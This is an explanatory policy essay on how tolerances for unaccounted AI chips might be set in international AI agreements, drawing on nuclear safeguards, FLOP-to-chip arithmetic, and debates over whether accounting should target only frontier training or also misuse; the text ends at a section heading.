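# Should AI chip accounting target only frontier advancement and leave misuse to other controls?

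## What chip accounting is and how a tolerance is set

Chip accounting means declaring, counting and checking a state's AI chips so that the number it has produced or acquired matches the number inspectors can locate. AI chips are the specialised processors that companies use to train and run systems such as ChatGPT; the best known come from the American firm Nvidia. No international agreement requires such accounting today. Researchers have drafted several that would, mostly because they fear that far more capable AI could cause a catastrophe, and because a government that agreed to limit its AI development would want evidence that its rivals were doing the same.

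A count of millions of chips is never exact, so an agreement that relies on one needs a tolerance, which is the amount of AI compute (computing power) that may stay unaccounted for before the parties treat the gap as a possible violation. The right tolerance depends on what the parties fear. Frontier advancement, meaning training or research that produces AI systems more capable than those that already exist or are permitted, has so far taken very large numbers of chips. Misuse, meaning the use of an existing model to cause serious harm, for example in a cyberattack or in work on a biological weapon, may take far fewer. Some argue that chip accounting should target only frontier advancement and leave misuse to other controls. Critics reply that a regime that openly tolerates a large hidden stock of chips will lose the trust it depends on.

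### Why chips, and what an account contains

Building an AI model takes chips, data, algorithms and skilled people. An inspector has little hope of counting algorithms or trained models, because an algorithm fits in an email and a trained model fits on a few hard drives. Chips are easier to count because they are physical objects, large training runs use thousands of them, and very few firms can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, describes this narrow supply chain. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines.

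Chip accounting borrows from nuclear arms control, where inspectors track uranium and plutonium rather than bomb designs. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that getting weapon-usable material is the hardest step towards a bomb, and that the material is unusually easy to track because it is rare and radioactive. Chips are also hard to make, but they aren't radioactive, and a crate of them looks like any other crate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) still favours tracking chips from the factory onwards over searching for secret data centres. It argues that a covert data centre may be hard to find, and that developers are learning to train one model across many sites, so several modest facilities can act as a single large one.

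In outline, the bookkeeping is a subtraction:

unaccounted chips = (opening stock + production + imports − exports − documented scrapping) − chips located

The figures inside the brackets come from chip factories, packaging plants, customs offices and states' declarations of what they hold. To establish the number of chips located, inspectors count them at the declared data centres and leave cameras so that nobody can move them out unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart also describe a less intrusive method, which verifies a chip's rough location from how quickly it responds to servers around the world. This method depends on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location.

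Public estimates suggest how large the gap in such a sum can be. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, gives 90% confidence intervals that mostly span a factor of about two. Chip makers seldom disclose exact sales, so Epoch AI infers Nvidia's shipments from revenue and prices. Delivered chips can wait weeks or months for installation. Chips probably last three to six years, and the database does not subtract retired ones. A companion database, *AI Chip Owners*, lists a significant minority of the world's compute under "Other" and leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total. Using these data, Koopmanschap and Barten can assign 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to an owning company. They expect that further work would trace much of the remaining 4.5 million but leave about a million with no known owner.

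Inspectors with access to factory records and company books could count chips much more accurately than outsiders who work from earnings calls. Epoch AI also finds that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so inspectors could settle a large part of the count with a handful of firms. The rest would be harder to count because it includes chips that were sold before anybody kept a register, resold through intermediaries, or scrapped without paperwork. A state could try to hide chips among these honest gaps, since a hidden chip looks the same as a lost one in the records.

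### The nuclear model

Nuclear inspectors have faced this problem for decades. At plants that process uranium or plutonium in bulk, the measured inventory never exactly matches the records, and inspectors call the difference "material unaccounted for". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep civil nuclear material out of weapons, lists hiding diverted material within that difference among the concealment methods its inspectors should expect.

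The agency uses a "significant quantity" to decide how much missing material should cause concern. The IAEA (2022), in its *Safeguards Glossary*, defines this as roughly the amount of material for which the possibility of a state making a nuclear bomb cannot be ruled out. The figure is 8 kilograms for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, in which at least 20% is the isotope uranium-235, it is 25 kilograms of that isotope. For uranium below 20%, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 10 tonnes of natural uranium. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days, but would need three to twelve months with low-enriched uranium.

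Inspectors plan their work around the significant quantity. At each facility, they aim to be able to conclude that nobody has diverted that much or more during an accounting period, whether all at once or in small amounts. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against reading it as the minimum a bomb needs. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms of plutonium, while the IAEA uses 8. Moore reckons that if the IAEA adopted the lower figure, inspectors would have to visit about twice as often. Even if everyone agreed that the lower figure was safer, it would cost more, and the agency is chronically short of money.

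The significant quantity is also not an allowance. A state bound by a comprehensive safeguards agreement breaks it by taking two kilograms of plutonium for a weapon, because the IAEA's definition of diversion has no lower limit, though inspectors may not notice. For AI, a significant quantity would be the amount of compute that would matter if a state hid it, and a tolerance would have to be below that amount to work.

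### Which chips the tolerance covers

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping anyone from using declared chips for a violation, bringing every new chip into the regime, and finding the chips that already exist outside it. The IAEA has roughly similar objectives under its comprehensive agreements: to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere else in the country.

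The size of the forbidden activity matters less when chips are declared, because inspectors know where each chip is. They can install tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. If doubt remains, they can have the power cut. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a lower limit does not by itself defeat these checks, because inspectors monitor every chip individually. It does make the checks more expensive, because more actors can break the rule and inspectors have to watch them all. Their conclusion depends on physical access that many governments would dislike, and they set aside legal and sovereignty objections. They also consider only dedicated AI chips, not consumer graphics cards.

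Even in a known data centre, some chip use can go unverified. Scher and Thiergart imagine a data centre that keeps a register of what its chips did and then shows that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation, though they admit this is not trivial to show. But a party that doubts the register can demand more access to the data centre, which it cannot do for one it doesn't know exists.

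New chips are also fairly easy to account for, because inspectors can follow each one from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation. Stealing chips along the way is easier when the thief needs fewer of them, but Koopmanschap and Barten see no particular number at which tracking abruptly fails, at least while secret factories for advanced chips remain infeasible. Searching for hidden chips, by contrast, gets harder as the hidden facility gets smaller, and they judge that it becomes sharply less effective below about 10,000 H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent is the AI computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip).

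The tolerance applies only to chips outside the accounts, so the dispute is narrower than the slogans on either side suggest. Under a loose tolerance, the parties could still check declared chips for misuse, at whatever scale they were willing to fund, but they would give up trying to rule out small hidden stocks.

### From a cap to a number of chips

Most proposals put their central rule in terms of FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total for a training run measures its size. A cap in FLOP becomes a number of chips by division:

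chips = FLOP cap ÷ (effective FLOP per second per chip × time in seconds)

A chip's effective rate is always well below its specified peak, because chips spend much of their time waiting for memory and for each other. If an H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about 40% of its specified peak in 16-bit arithmetic, it delivers about 1.26 × 10²² FLOP over the roughly 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds in a year. At that rate, completing a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in a year takes about 79,000 chips, a run of 10²⁵ about 790, and a run of 10²⁴ about 79.

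The rate is an assumption, and a violator could exceed it. Epoch AI believes that the major laboratories now widely train in 8-bit arithmetic, which in the best case would double the speed and halve the number of chips needed. Training time matters even more. A violator who wants 10²⁷ FLOP needs about 317,000 chips to reach it in three months, but only about 20,000 to reach it in four years. Chips that inspectors miss this year will still be there next year, so a tolerance calculated for a single year is somewhat generous, even though a four-year training run would be strange in such a fast-moving field. The tolerance also has to cover all of a state's hidden chips, not just those at the largest site, because a violator can pool chips by training across several sites.

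Koopmanschap and Barten tabulate the caps in four 2025 proposals. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* and *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, both prohibit training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, sets the cap at 10²⁵ FLOP. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, sets it at 10²⁴ FLOP. Three of the four also set a lower threshold, above which a run needs a licence or is monitored.

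| Proposal | Prohibited above (FLOP) | H100s needed for a year | Licensed or monitored above (FLOP) | H100s needed for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 79,000 | 10²⁵ | 790 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 79,000 | 10²⁵ | 790 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | 790 | none listed | n/a |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10²⁴ | 79 | 10²² | fewer than 1 |

*Caps as Koopmanschap and Barten list them; chip numbers from the formula above.*

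Some proposals set further limits that affect the tolerance. Miotti and colleagues also cap processing speed at 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, which at the assumed rate is 25,000 H100s. A hidden stock of chips could therefore break their speed limit while still far too small to break their training limit within a year. Aguirre's speed cap is ten times higher, and a cluster running at that speed would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in less than four months. The MIRI draft adds a cap of 10²³ FLOP on further training of a finished model, which eight H100s could reach in a year, and sets the threshold for monitoring at 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would need about six months to pass the cap on further training and about five years to pass the cap on new models.

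All four proposals are meant to stop dangerous frontier development, but the number of hidden chips needed to violate them within a year varies by a factor of a thousand. Targeting the frontier therefore permits a loose tolerance only if the cap is high. Under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, inspectors could miss tens of thousands of chips without missing a violation. Under the MIRI cap, they could miss only about nine standard eight-chip servers, a tight tolerance even before accounting for misuse.

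Koopmanschap and Barten note that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given dangerous capability, so even an agreement that starts with a high cap would have to lower it over time to keep covering that capability. The tolerance would have to fall with the cap.

### What one per cent would mean

A drafter might skip this arithmetic and set the tolerance at a round percentage, such as 1%. How strict that is depends on the size of the world's stock. Koopmanschap and Barten give 20.2 million "frontier AI chips" and credit Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the compute sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, so the 20.2 million figure is almost certainly in that unit and not a count of physical chips. Inspectors count physical chips, so they would need to distinguish the two units. One of Google's TPUv7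 chips, for example, performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100 and so counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

The stock has grown since then. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also from Epoch AI, finds that total computing capacity rose 2.6-fold in a year. A Russian trade-press report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives the period as the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. Cumulative sales at the start of that period were about 12 million H100-equivalents. Multiplying that estimate by the growth estimate gives roughly 31 million by mid-2026, though this is not a published count.

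One per cent of the stock was thus about 200,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and about 310,000 by the middle of 2026. At the assumed rate, the larger number could perform 3.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, nearly four times the highest cap in the table. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Elon Musk's SpaceXAI was using 615,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and OpenAI, the heaviest user, 1.74 million. A 1% gap in the mid-2026 accounts would therefore equal about half the computing capacity SpaceXAI was using six months earlier.

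To keep the hidden stock below 79,000, inspectors would have had to account for about 99.75% of the world's compute in mid-2026. Under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, they could have lost track of at most about one chip in 40,000, and under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, about one in 400,000.

A percentage tolerance also permits more hidden compute as the stock of chips grows. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A 1% tolerance would have let through 120,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2025 and more than twice as many a year later, even though nobody had decided that hidden compute had become safer. A fixed tolerance avoids this problem, but inspectors would have to be more precise every year, because 79,000 H100-equivalents was about 0.66% of the stock in mid-2025 and 0.25% in mid-2026.

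So a tolerance has to start from an amount of compute that somebody considers dangerous. The formula works with any such amount, whether it is the compute needed to train a new frontier model, to train an existing one further, or to run a stolen model against a power company's network for a few weeks. Whoever sets the tolerance therefore has to choose which dangerous activity to base it on.

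## The case for aiming accounting only at frontier advancement

One answer is to base the tolerance on frontier advancement and nothing else. People who favour it don't think misuse is harmless. They think that counting chips is a poor way to stop it, and that an agreement that promised to do so would be intrusive and would still fail. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Misuse needs few chips. Someone who wants to cause harm with an existing model has to run it, or perhaps fine-tune it (train it a little further), and both take far less compute than building a new frontier model.
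2. Accounting cannot find few chips. Inspectors who could find a hidden campus of tens of thousands of chips could not find a few dozen in a basement.
3. Other controls act closer to the harm. An AI company can refuse a dangerous request, a firm that makes DNA can refuse a dangerous order, and a software company can repair a flaw before anyone exploits it, however many chips the attacker has.
4. Stretching accounting to cover misuse adds intrusion without assurance. Inspectors would have to check many more owners and would still miss the small stocks that misuse needs.
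5. Therefore the parties should judge chip accounting by whether it detects frontier advancement, and set the tolerance accordingly.

The first three premises are empirical, and later sections test them against the evidence on misuse compute, detection and the other controls. The fourth is partly logical, since looking for small stocks gives no assurance if they are impossible to find, but how much the extra inspections would intrude is an empirical question.

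If misuse needs few chips and inspectors can't find so few, accounting won't stop misuse, however badly other controls perform. The argument also depends on its premise about other controls because good safeguards make that gap tolerable. Without them, a government might accept the argument's claims about the limits of accounting and still conclude that the world needs a much stricter agreement, one that keeps dangerous models from existing at all.

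The argument combines premises from several groups of researchers. Each group accepts one or two of the premises, usually for its own reasons, but does not draw the argument's conclusion.

### Dangerous models that need little compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues at length for regulating AI through chips, so its account of where the method fails carries some weight. It points out that a specialised model can be very good at one task with little training compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, outperformed humans after fewer than 10²³ training operations, about a hundredth of what a model like GPT-4 took. Dangerous capabilities can also appear after training. With $200 and a single GPU, researchers fine-tuned away the safety features of Llama 2 Chat, a Meta model whose weights (the numbers that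 make up a trained model) were public. The altered model answered the vast majority of harmful requests. Inference (running a trained model to get outputs) can take even less compute, and a user may need only a few runs to get a useful protein prediction.

Sastry and colleagues conclude that compute governance cannot reliably "reach" the hardware needed to create such models or run a few copies of them, and that regulators will need other policies. This is close to the first two premises combined.

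Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, take the same view of biological design tools, which are AI systems trained on biological data that help scientists design proteins and other biological agents, whether for a vaccine or for a pathogen. One popular open-source example, RoseTTAFold, took four weeks to train on eight V100s, an older Nvidia chip. They calculate that this used at most 3.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP and would have cost about $10,000 at 2023 cloud prices. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report biological models only above 10²³ FLOP. Moulange and colleagues place RoseTTAFold three orders of magnitude below that threshold, although by their own figures the gap is about 270-fold.

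At the rate assumed in the previous section, one H100 could do the same training in eleven days. Moulange and colleagues call compute controls "an impractical choice" for models this small. They add that the developers are scattered across universities and start-ups in many countries, so a regulator would spend more time and money on tracking compliance, and developers could move to wherever the rules were weakest. They list 25 other measures and single out seven as the most promising:

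- testing models for dangerous capabilities
- reporting of vulnerabilities
- structured access to models
- identity checks on customers
- screening of DNA orders
- securing laboratory equipment
- shared infrastructure for distributing models

This supports the premise that misuse needs few chips, at least for one field, and shows what acting closer to the harm would involve, but it doesn't establish that the alternatives work. Moulange and colleagues say that how well existing measures work is heavily contested, and that some of their own proposals fail once a developer publishes a model's weights. They also don't discuss international chip accounting. They expect misuse to come first from well-resourced groups, such as state bioweapons programmes, rather than amateurs. A state programme wouldn't need a hidden stock of chips, since a month's work on eight processors could easily pass unnoticed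 among ordinary jobs in a declared data centre.

### Where researchers draw the line

Because of these limits, Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails for compute governance. Governments should exclude small-scale AI compute and non-AI chips, use methods that preserve privacy, apply compute controls only where the risk justifies acting in advance, review the controls at least once a year, and set legal safeguards for all of them.

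The first guardrail relies on AI chips being rare. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so a narrow rule can leave nearly all computing unaffected. They also calculate that a training run of 10²⁶ operations would have cost at least $100 million at the cloud prices of the time, which no consumer, university laboratory or start-up would have paid. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likewise argues that thresholds in domestic regulation can spare small companies and academics, but warns that they are not infallible.

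The guardrail on acting in advance doesn't exclude misuse from compute controls, so it helps the argument less than it appears to. Most law works after the fact, through fines, taxes and lawsuits. Sastry and colleagues would reserve compute controls for harms so large that nobody could pay for them afterwards, such as catastrophic risks and threats to national security. An engineered pandemic would certainly qualify. Their scheme excludes misuse for a different, practical reason, which is that small-scale compute is hard to reach and trying to reach it would burden many harmless users. They support the premises about small-scale misuse and intrusion, but they don't say that a treaty should set its tolerance by the frontier alone.

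They also treat the other controls as work still to do. They write that if governments follow the advice to leave small-scale compute alone, many risky capabilities will become available on "ungovernable" hardware, and society will have to use its large, governable computers to develop defences in time.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) study ways to verify rules on "large-scale" AI, defined as the use of thousands of high-end AI chips over several months. They argue that checking smaller activity would intrude on weaker clusters and even consumer hardware, and would require more precise instruments. Many verification methods rely on random samples and approximate measurements, so a small violation can look like statistical noise. They suggest that an even higher threshold, perhaps hundreds of thousands of chips, might work better, since frontier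 development was already approaching that scale in early 2025.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this approach leaves out small deployments. They say this limit might be a "feature" because it restrains government overreach, but it isn't clear to them that a frontier model must be deployed at scale to be dangerous. They also think two of their six verification methods might work on small deployments, namely security features built into chips and separate devices that intercept the data passing between chips. Both could give a full record of what a chip does. The other methods probably wouldn't work at that scale. Whistleblowers and interviews are weak when an operation needs only a few people, and a small job falls within a power sensor's margin of error.

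Baker and colleagues accept that small-scale use is hard to verify, with a partial exception, and they share the worry about intrusion. But their scope covers large deployments of existing models as well as frontier advancement, and they mention disinformation farms and cyberattacks as secret uses that verifiers might want to find. A state that ran a cyberattack on 5,000 hidden chips for several months would fall inside their scope. Inspectors could ignore the same operation under a frontier-only tolerance with a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, which allows about 79,000 missing H100s. Citing this work in favour of the frontier-only view therefore treats a distinction based on scale as if it were based on purpose.

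### What a low threshold costs

MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), shows what a low threshold involves. It would require every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to sit in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Each state would register the location, type and quantity of the chips, with serial numbers where they exist, and update the register at least every 90 days. It would also give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction. Owners of small clusters may have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues don't consider very onerous because cloud customers already work that way.

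The number of owners rises quickly as the threshold falls. The 310,000 H100-equivalents that made up 1% of the world's stock in mid-2026 would fill 31 sites of 10,000 each, or about 18,000 clusters of 17, the smallest whole number of H100s that the MIRI draft requires a state to declare. Nobody has published how the world's small clusters are distributed, so these figures only indicate the scale of the difference. A few dozen sites would be enough work for one inspectorate, but 18,000 would need an organization more like a national tax authority. Smaller undeclared clusters are also harder to find, partly because, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, more buildings could house them, and they have fewer employees and leave fewer traces in public records.

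More candidate buildings also mean more false alarms. Inspectors who respond to an alarm need to know how likely it is to be real:

share of alarms that are real = violators flagged ÷ (violators flagged + innocent sites × false-alarm rate)

Suppose one violator hides among 1,000 candidate sites, and a screening method always flags the violator but also flags 1% of innocent sites. Inspectors get about 11 alarms, and one is real. If a lower threshold raises the number of candidates to 100,000, the same method produces about 1,000 alarms, and only one is real. Each false alarm could lead inspectors to demand entry to somebody's building, and the owner might refuse, which would look like guilt.

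The 1% figure is hypothetical, because nobody knows the true rate. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that no published study gives a false-positive rate for detecting AI training from power use. Power data alone cannot distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modelling. Ansari cites classifiers that identify AI training with 95% accuracy inside cooperative data centres, where software can also draw on network traffic and chip activity. But researchers have not systematically tested these classifiers against operators who disguise their work.

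A low threshold also exposes more private and military computing. Sastry and colleagues warn that monitoring computation can reveal personal information and trade secrets, that cloud customers expect protection from their own provider, and that military data centres may be especially sensitive to disclosure. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) is fairly optimistic about verification in general but expects severe political challenges for any detailed regulation of mobile AI devices in areas such as weapons. A treaty aimed at sites with 10,000 chips would seldom cover such equipment, but one that tried to rule out misuse would bring inspectors much closer to it, because a few servers on a military base could be enough for misuse. Governments that might let a rival inspect their largest data centres would probably refuse this closer inspection.

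These costs are a good reason to avoid a low threshold, but they don't by themselves favour the frontier-only view. The MIRI threshold is meant to prevent the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks), not to catch misuse. Concern about frontier training can itself justify a low threshold because, as Scher and Thiergart warn, developers can split a large run across several modest sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* describes a more extreme case, in which an evader could spread thousands of GPUs over small nodes, each below the reporting threshold, and deny any wrongdoing if inspectors found one.

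Supporters of the frontier-only view can answer this by separating the tolerance from the reporting threshold, which is the smallest cluster that an owner must declare. A violator who needs 79,000 H100s and hides them in nodes of 16 has to run more than 4,900 nodes. If inspectors had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of finding each node, they would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one. A misuser with a single node would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being found. So even where frontier and misuse rules share a low reporting threshold, a very incomplete search can be enough to enforce the frontier rules but not the misuse rules. A discovered node would give inspectors a lead, though it wouldn't prove that there was a forbidden training run.

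### Ordinary regulation or a surveillance state

In July 2026, people began to argue publicly about how bad the intrusion would be. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a detailed scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* calls this policy Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Several critics said its chip rules amounted to an Orwellian surveillance state.

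Scott Alexander (2026) replied in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the rules resemble ordinary industrial regulation. Chip factories, large customers and data centres would register with the government and submit to inspections. Customers would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train AI would publish basic facts about their work and prove that they run the code they claim, and eventually either government could halt the chips remotely. Alexander compares this with American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax, under which factories and pharmacies also register and accept inspections. Those controls annoy doctors and patients and sometimes contribute to shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and he doesn't think the controls have created a surveillance state.

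He roughly guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to about the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance. The guess combines his own estimate (40th to 75th), a chip expert's (20th to 95th) and an AI model's (60th to 97th).

Alexander's reply weakens the claim that chip accounting is intrusive in itself, but it also shows how much depends on scope. He says that regulating AI chip factories would be easier than regulating Xanax factories because there are fewer of them and bigger companies own them. That advantage disappears when inspectors turn to thousands of small clusters. His comparison suggests that the result might still be bearable, since drug rules already reach every pharmacy. But drug regulation is useful even when some pills go untracked, whereas a regime meant to rule out small-scale misuse would have to find nearly every server.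 The lack of assurance is therefore the stronger half of the fourth premise, and the intrusion matters mainly because it would provide so little assurance.

Consumer hardware is the hardest case for this view. Alexander reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, and no government could arrange that in secret. But if production of consumer hardware were on course to roughly double, Plan A might limit it through tradable permits or require chips that cannot train AI.

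Some readers objected strongly to this. Owners of powerful home computers, some of which contain retired server parts, feared that they would eventually need permission to own their machines. Others doubted that a manufacturer could make a chip that handles graphics but not AI, since both rely on much the same arithmetic, and they disliked the idea of hardware that restricts what its owner can do. One reader predicted that chipmakers would design products just below the legal limit, that those products would become the cheapest way to train AI, and that regulators would have to keep widening the rules. Defenders replied that laws often set arbitrary limits, and that AI chips differ measurably from gaming chips.

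One of the objectors also proposed a compromise of keeping a wide gap between the largest systems and home computers, and raising the limit as technology improves. Plan A might allow a limit of this kind, since its ceiling on capabilities rises gradually. A regime aimed at misuse couldn't, because a model that can help somebody make a weapon doesn't become safer when home computers improve, and better algorithms may let it run on less hardware. A long halt such as MIRI's couldn't raise its limits either, so the readers' fears apply to some frontier regimes too. Alexander defends one particular set of frontier controls and doesn't argue that accounting should ignore misuse.

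### Whether a frontier cap also limits misuse

Supporters of the frontier-only view also argue that a cap on the frontier indirectly limits misuse. For this argument, Sastry and colleagues draw on work by Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) on how AI capabilities spread. As algorithms and chips improve, any given capability gets cheaper, so people with little compute eventually acquire capabilities that only the largest developers once had. The largest developers benefit from the same improvements and stay ahead as long as extra compute keeps improving their models. Dangerous capabilities should therefore appear first among a few companies that governments can regulate, and reach everyone else later.

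A simple model gives the length of the delay for somebody who has to train a model from scratch:

delay in years = log(frontier compute ÷ misuser's compute) ÷ log(yearly gain in efficiency)

A frontier training run might use 10²⁷ FLOP, while a misuser with one eight-chip server gets about 10²³ FLOP in a year. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold every year, the misuser would be a little over eight years behind the frontier. If it fell tenfold, the delay would be four years. Both rates are only illustrations, but at either one, the frontier determines what small actors will be able to do several years later. If an agreement stops the frontier from advancing, small actors will eventually have no new capabilities left to acquire.

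Scher and colleagues say that a halt would also be an effective tool against the misuse of powerful AI. They would restrict research into better algorithms as well as training runs. A cap on compute alone wouldn't freeze the frontier, because developers working at the cap could still build better models every year. Sastry and colleagues suggest, more modestly, that compute policy may affect when a capability spreads, and to whom, more than whether it spreads at all. On this view, a cap delays the spread of a capability, and its value against misuse depends on what governments do in the meantime.

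The model also applies only if the misuser has to train something. Someone who obtains a frontier model's weights avoids the training and the delay. Sastry and colleagues see this as a serious flaw in the comparison with nuclear weapons, because someone with a published bomb design still needs uranium, while a person with moderate expertise can use published weights without the compute that the original developer needed.

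A frontier cap does nothing about models that developers have already released, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. They count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with public weights, and consider it infeasible to stop people from using those. They hope only to prevent large modifications by capping further training. The researchers who removed Llama 2 Chat's safety features used far less compute than that cap allows.

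How much this matters depends on when an agreement starts. In July 2026, Alexander expected open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos within six to twelve months if trends held. The US government had temporarily banned Fable over fears of hacking and terrorism, and Anthropic was withholding Mythos from the public. Plan A would end the training of new open-weight models only after 2030, and models already released by then would stay available whatever the cap. Better weight security can't undo their release, and a user who runs one privately can avoid the provider's filters and train away its refusals. Preventing misuse would then depend mostly on domain defences, such as DNA screening and faster repair of software flaws.

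## The case that a high tolerance costs an agreement its legitimacy

Critics of the frontier-only view also argue that an agreement lasts only as long as governments and voters believe in it, and that few people will believe in one that openly lets tens of thousands of advanced chips go missing. Nobody seems to have published this argument in full, though parts of it appear in work on other questions, so it has to be judged mostly on its merits.

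The argument runs together four claims:

- A published tolerance looks like permission to hide chips.
- States outside the AI race worry more about misuse than about the frontier, so a frontier-only regime offers them little.
- Each rival will suspect the other of hiding as many chips as the tolerance allows.
- Domestic opponents will use whatever uncertainty remains to attack the agreement.

Any of these could be true without the others, and a stricter tolerance would help with some and make others worse.

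Legitimacy matters more if nobody can use force or remote control to uphold the agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that no signatory can switch off another's chips. In that case, the great powers would face only minor material penalties for cheating, and their main reason to comply would be to protect their reputations. Breaking the agreement would do little damage to a state's reputation if everyone already regarded the rule as a sham.

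### Whether a published tolerance is permission

Under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, the tolerance is about 79,000 H100s. A defence ministry that reads this number learns how many chips it can hide without prompting a complaint. Keeping the number secret wouldn't help much, because anyone can work it out by dividing the cap by the speed of a chip.

Supporters of the frontier-only view can answer that the tolerance determines when inspectors raise an alarm, not what the agreement allows. The agreement could require states to declare every chip, or every cluster above some small size, while inspectors plan around a much larger gap, much as nuclear inspectors do with the significant quantity. A state with 5,000 undeclared chips would then be in breach even if nobody noticed.

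Many drivers go over the speed limit by as much as the police tolerate, and states could treat a tolerance for undeclared chips the same way. The distinction between what the agreement prohibits and what triggers an alarm only matters if a state faces consequences when a small hidden stock is discovered, for instance through a whistleblower. Extra inspections or the loss of access to imported chips would keep it risky to hide 5,000 chips. Without such consequences, the critics are right that the tolerance amounts to permission. Careful drafting can therefore answer most of this objection, but the frontier-only side has to accept a duty to declare chips that covers far smaller stocks than those it is concerned about.

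### What states outside the race would gain

A cap on frontier training restrains only a handful of countries. Most governments have no laboratory that could approach it, and they may worry more about misuse, such as an attack on their hospitals or banks. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The closest support is *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a commentary from the London policy institute Chatham House. It advises middle powers to be careful about relying for their security on AI systems they don't control, but its concern is dependence on Washington and Beijing rather than misuse.

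These states matter even to a regime aimed only at the frontier, because chips pass through them. Chatham House mentions allegations that smugglers have used Malaysia and Singapore as grey markets for chips bound for China. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could bring in nearly every other state by offering access to chips and threatening sanctions. In their draft, those two countries also fund the inspectorate, and each can veto its decisions. The offer of chips and the threat of sanctions might well persuade states to sign, but a customs service that sees no benefit in the agreement may not search many shipments.

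Dividing the tolerance among states raises a question of fairness. If each of roughly 190 states could lose track of 79,000 H100s, the total would be about 15 million, or nearly half the world's estimated stock in mid-2026. The parties would therefore have to share a single tolerance. If they shared it in proportion to each country's chips, a country with half the world's stock would get about 39,500 and a country with 5,000 chips would get 13. Every other party would know that the strongest state had by far the most room to hide chips.

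A stricter tolerance would shrink these numbers but leave the proportions the same. It might also make the bargain worse for small countries. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would hardly affect a university in Chile, but the MIRI draft would require the university to declare its servers if it had three with eight chips each. Finke argues that signatories are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty, and that it takes less to provoke them when nobody can switch off their chips.

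The frontier-only side can also offer these governments what they are said to want more directly, for example by helping them screen DNA orders or repair software. If they accept that superintelligence endangers everybody, they also gain from the frontier cap. So this claim is a good reason to include commitments on misuse in the agreement, but it doesn't show that they belong in the chip count.

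### Whether rivals would fill the allowance

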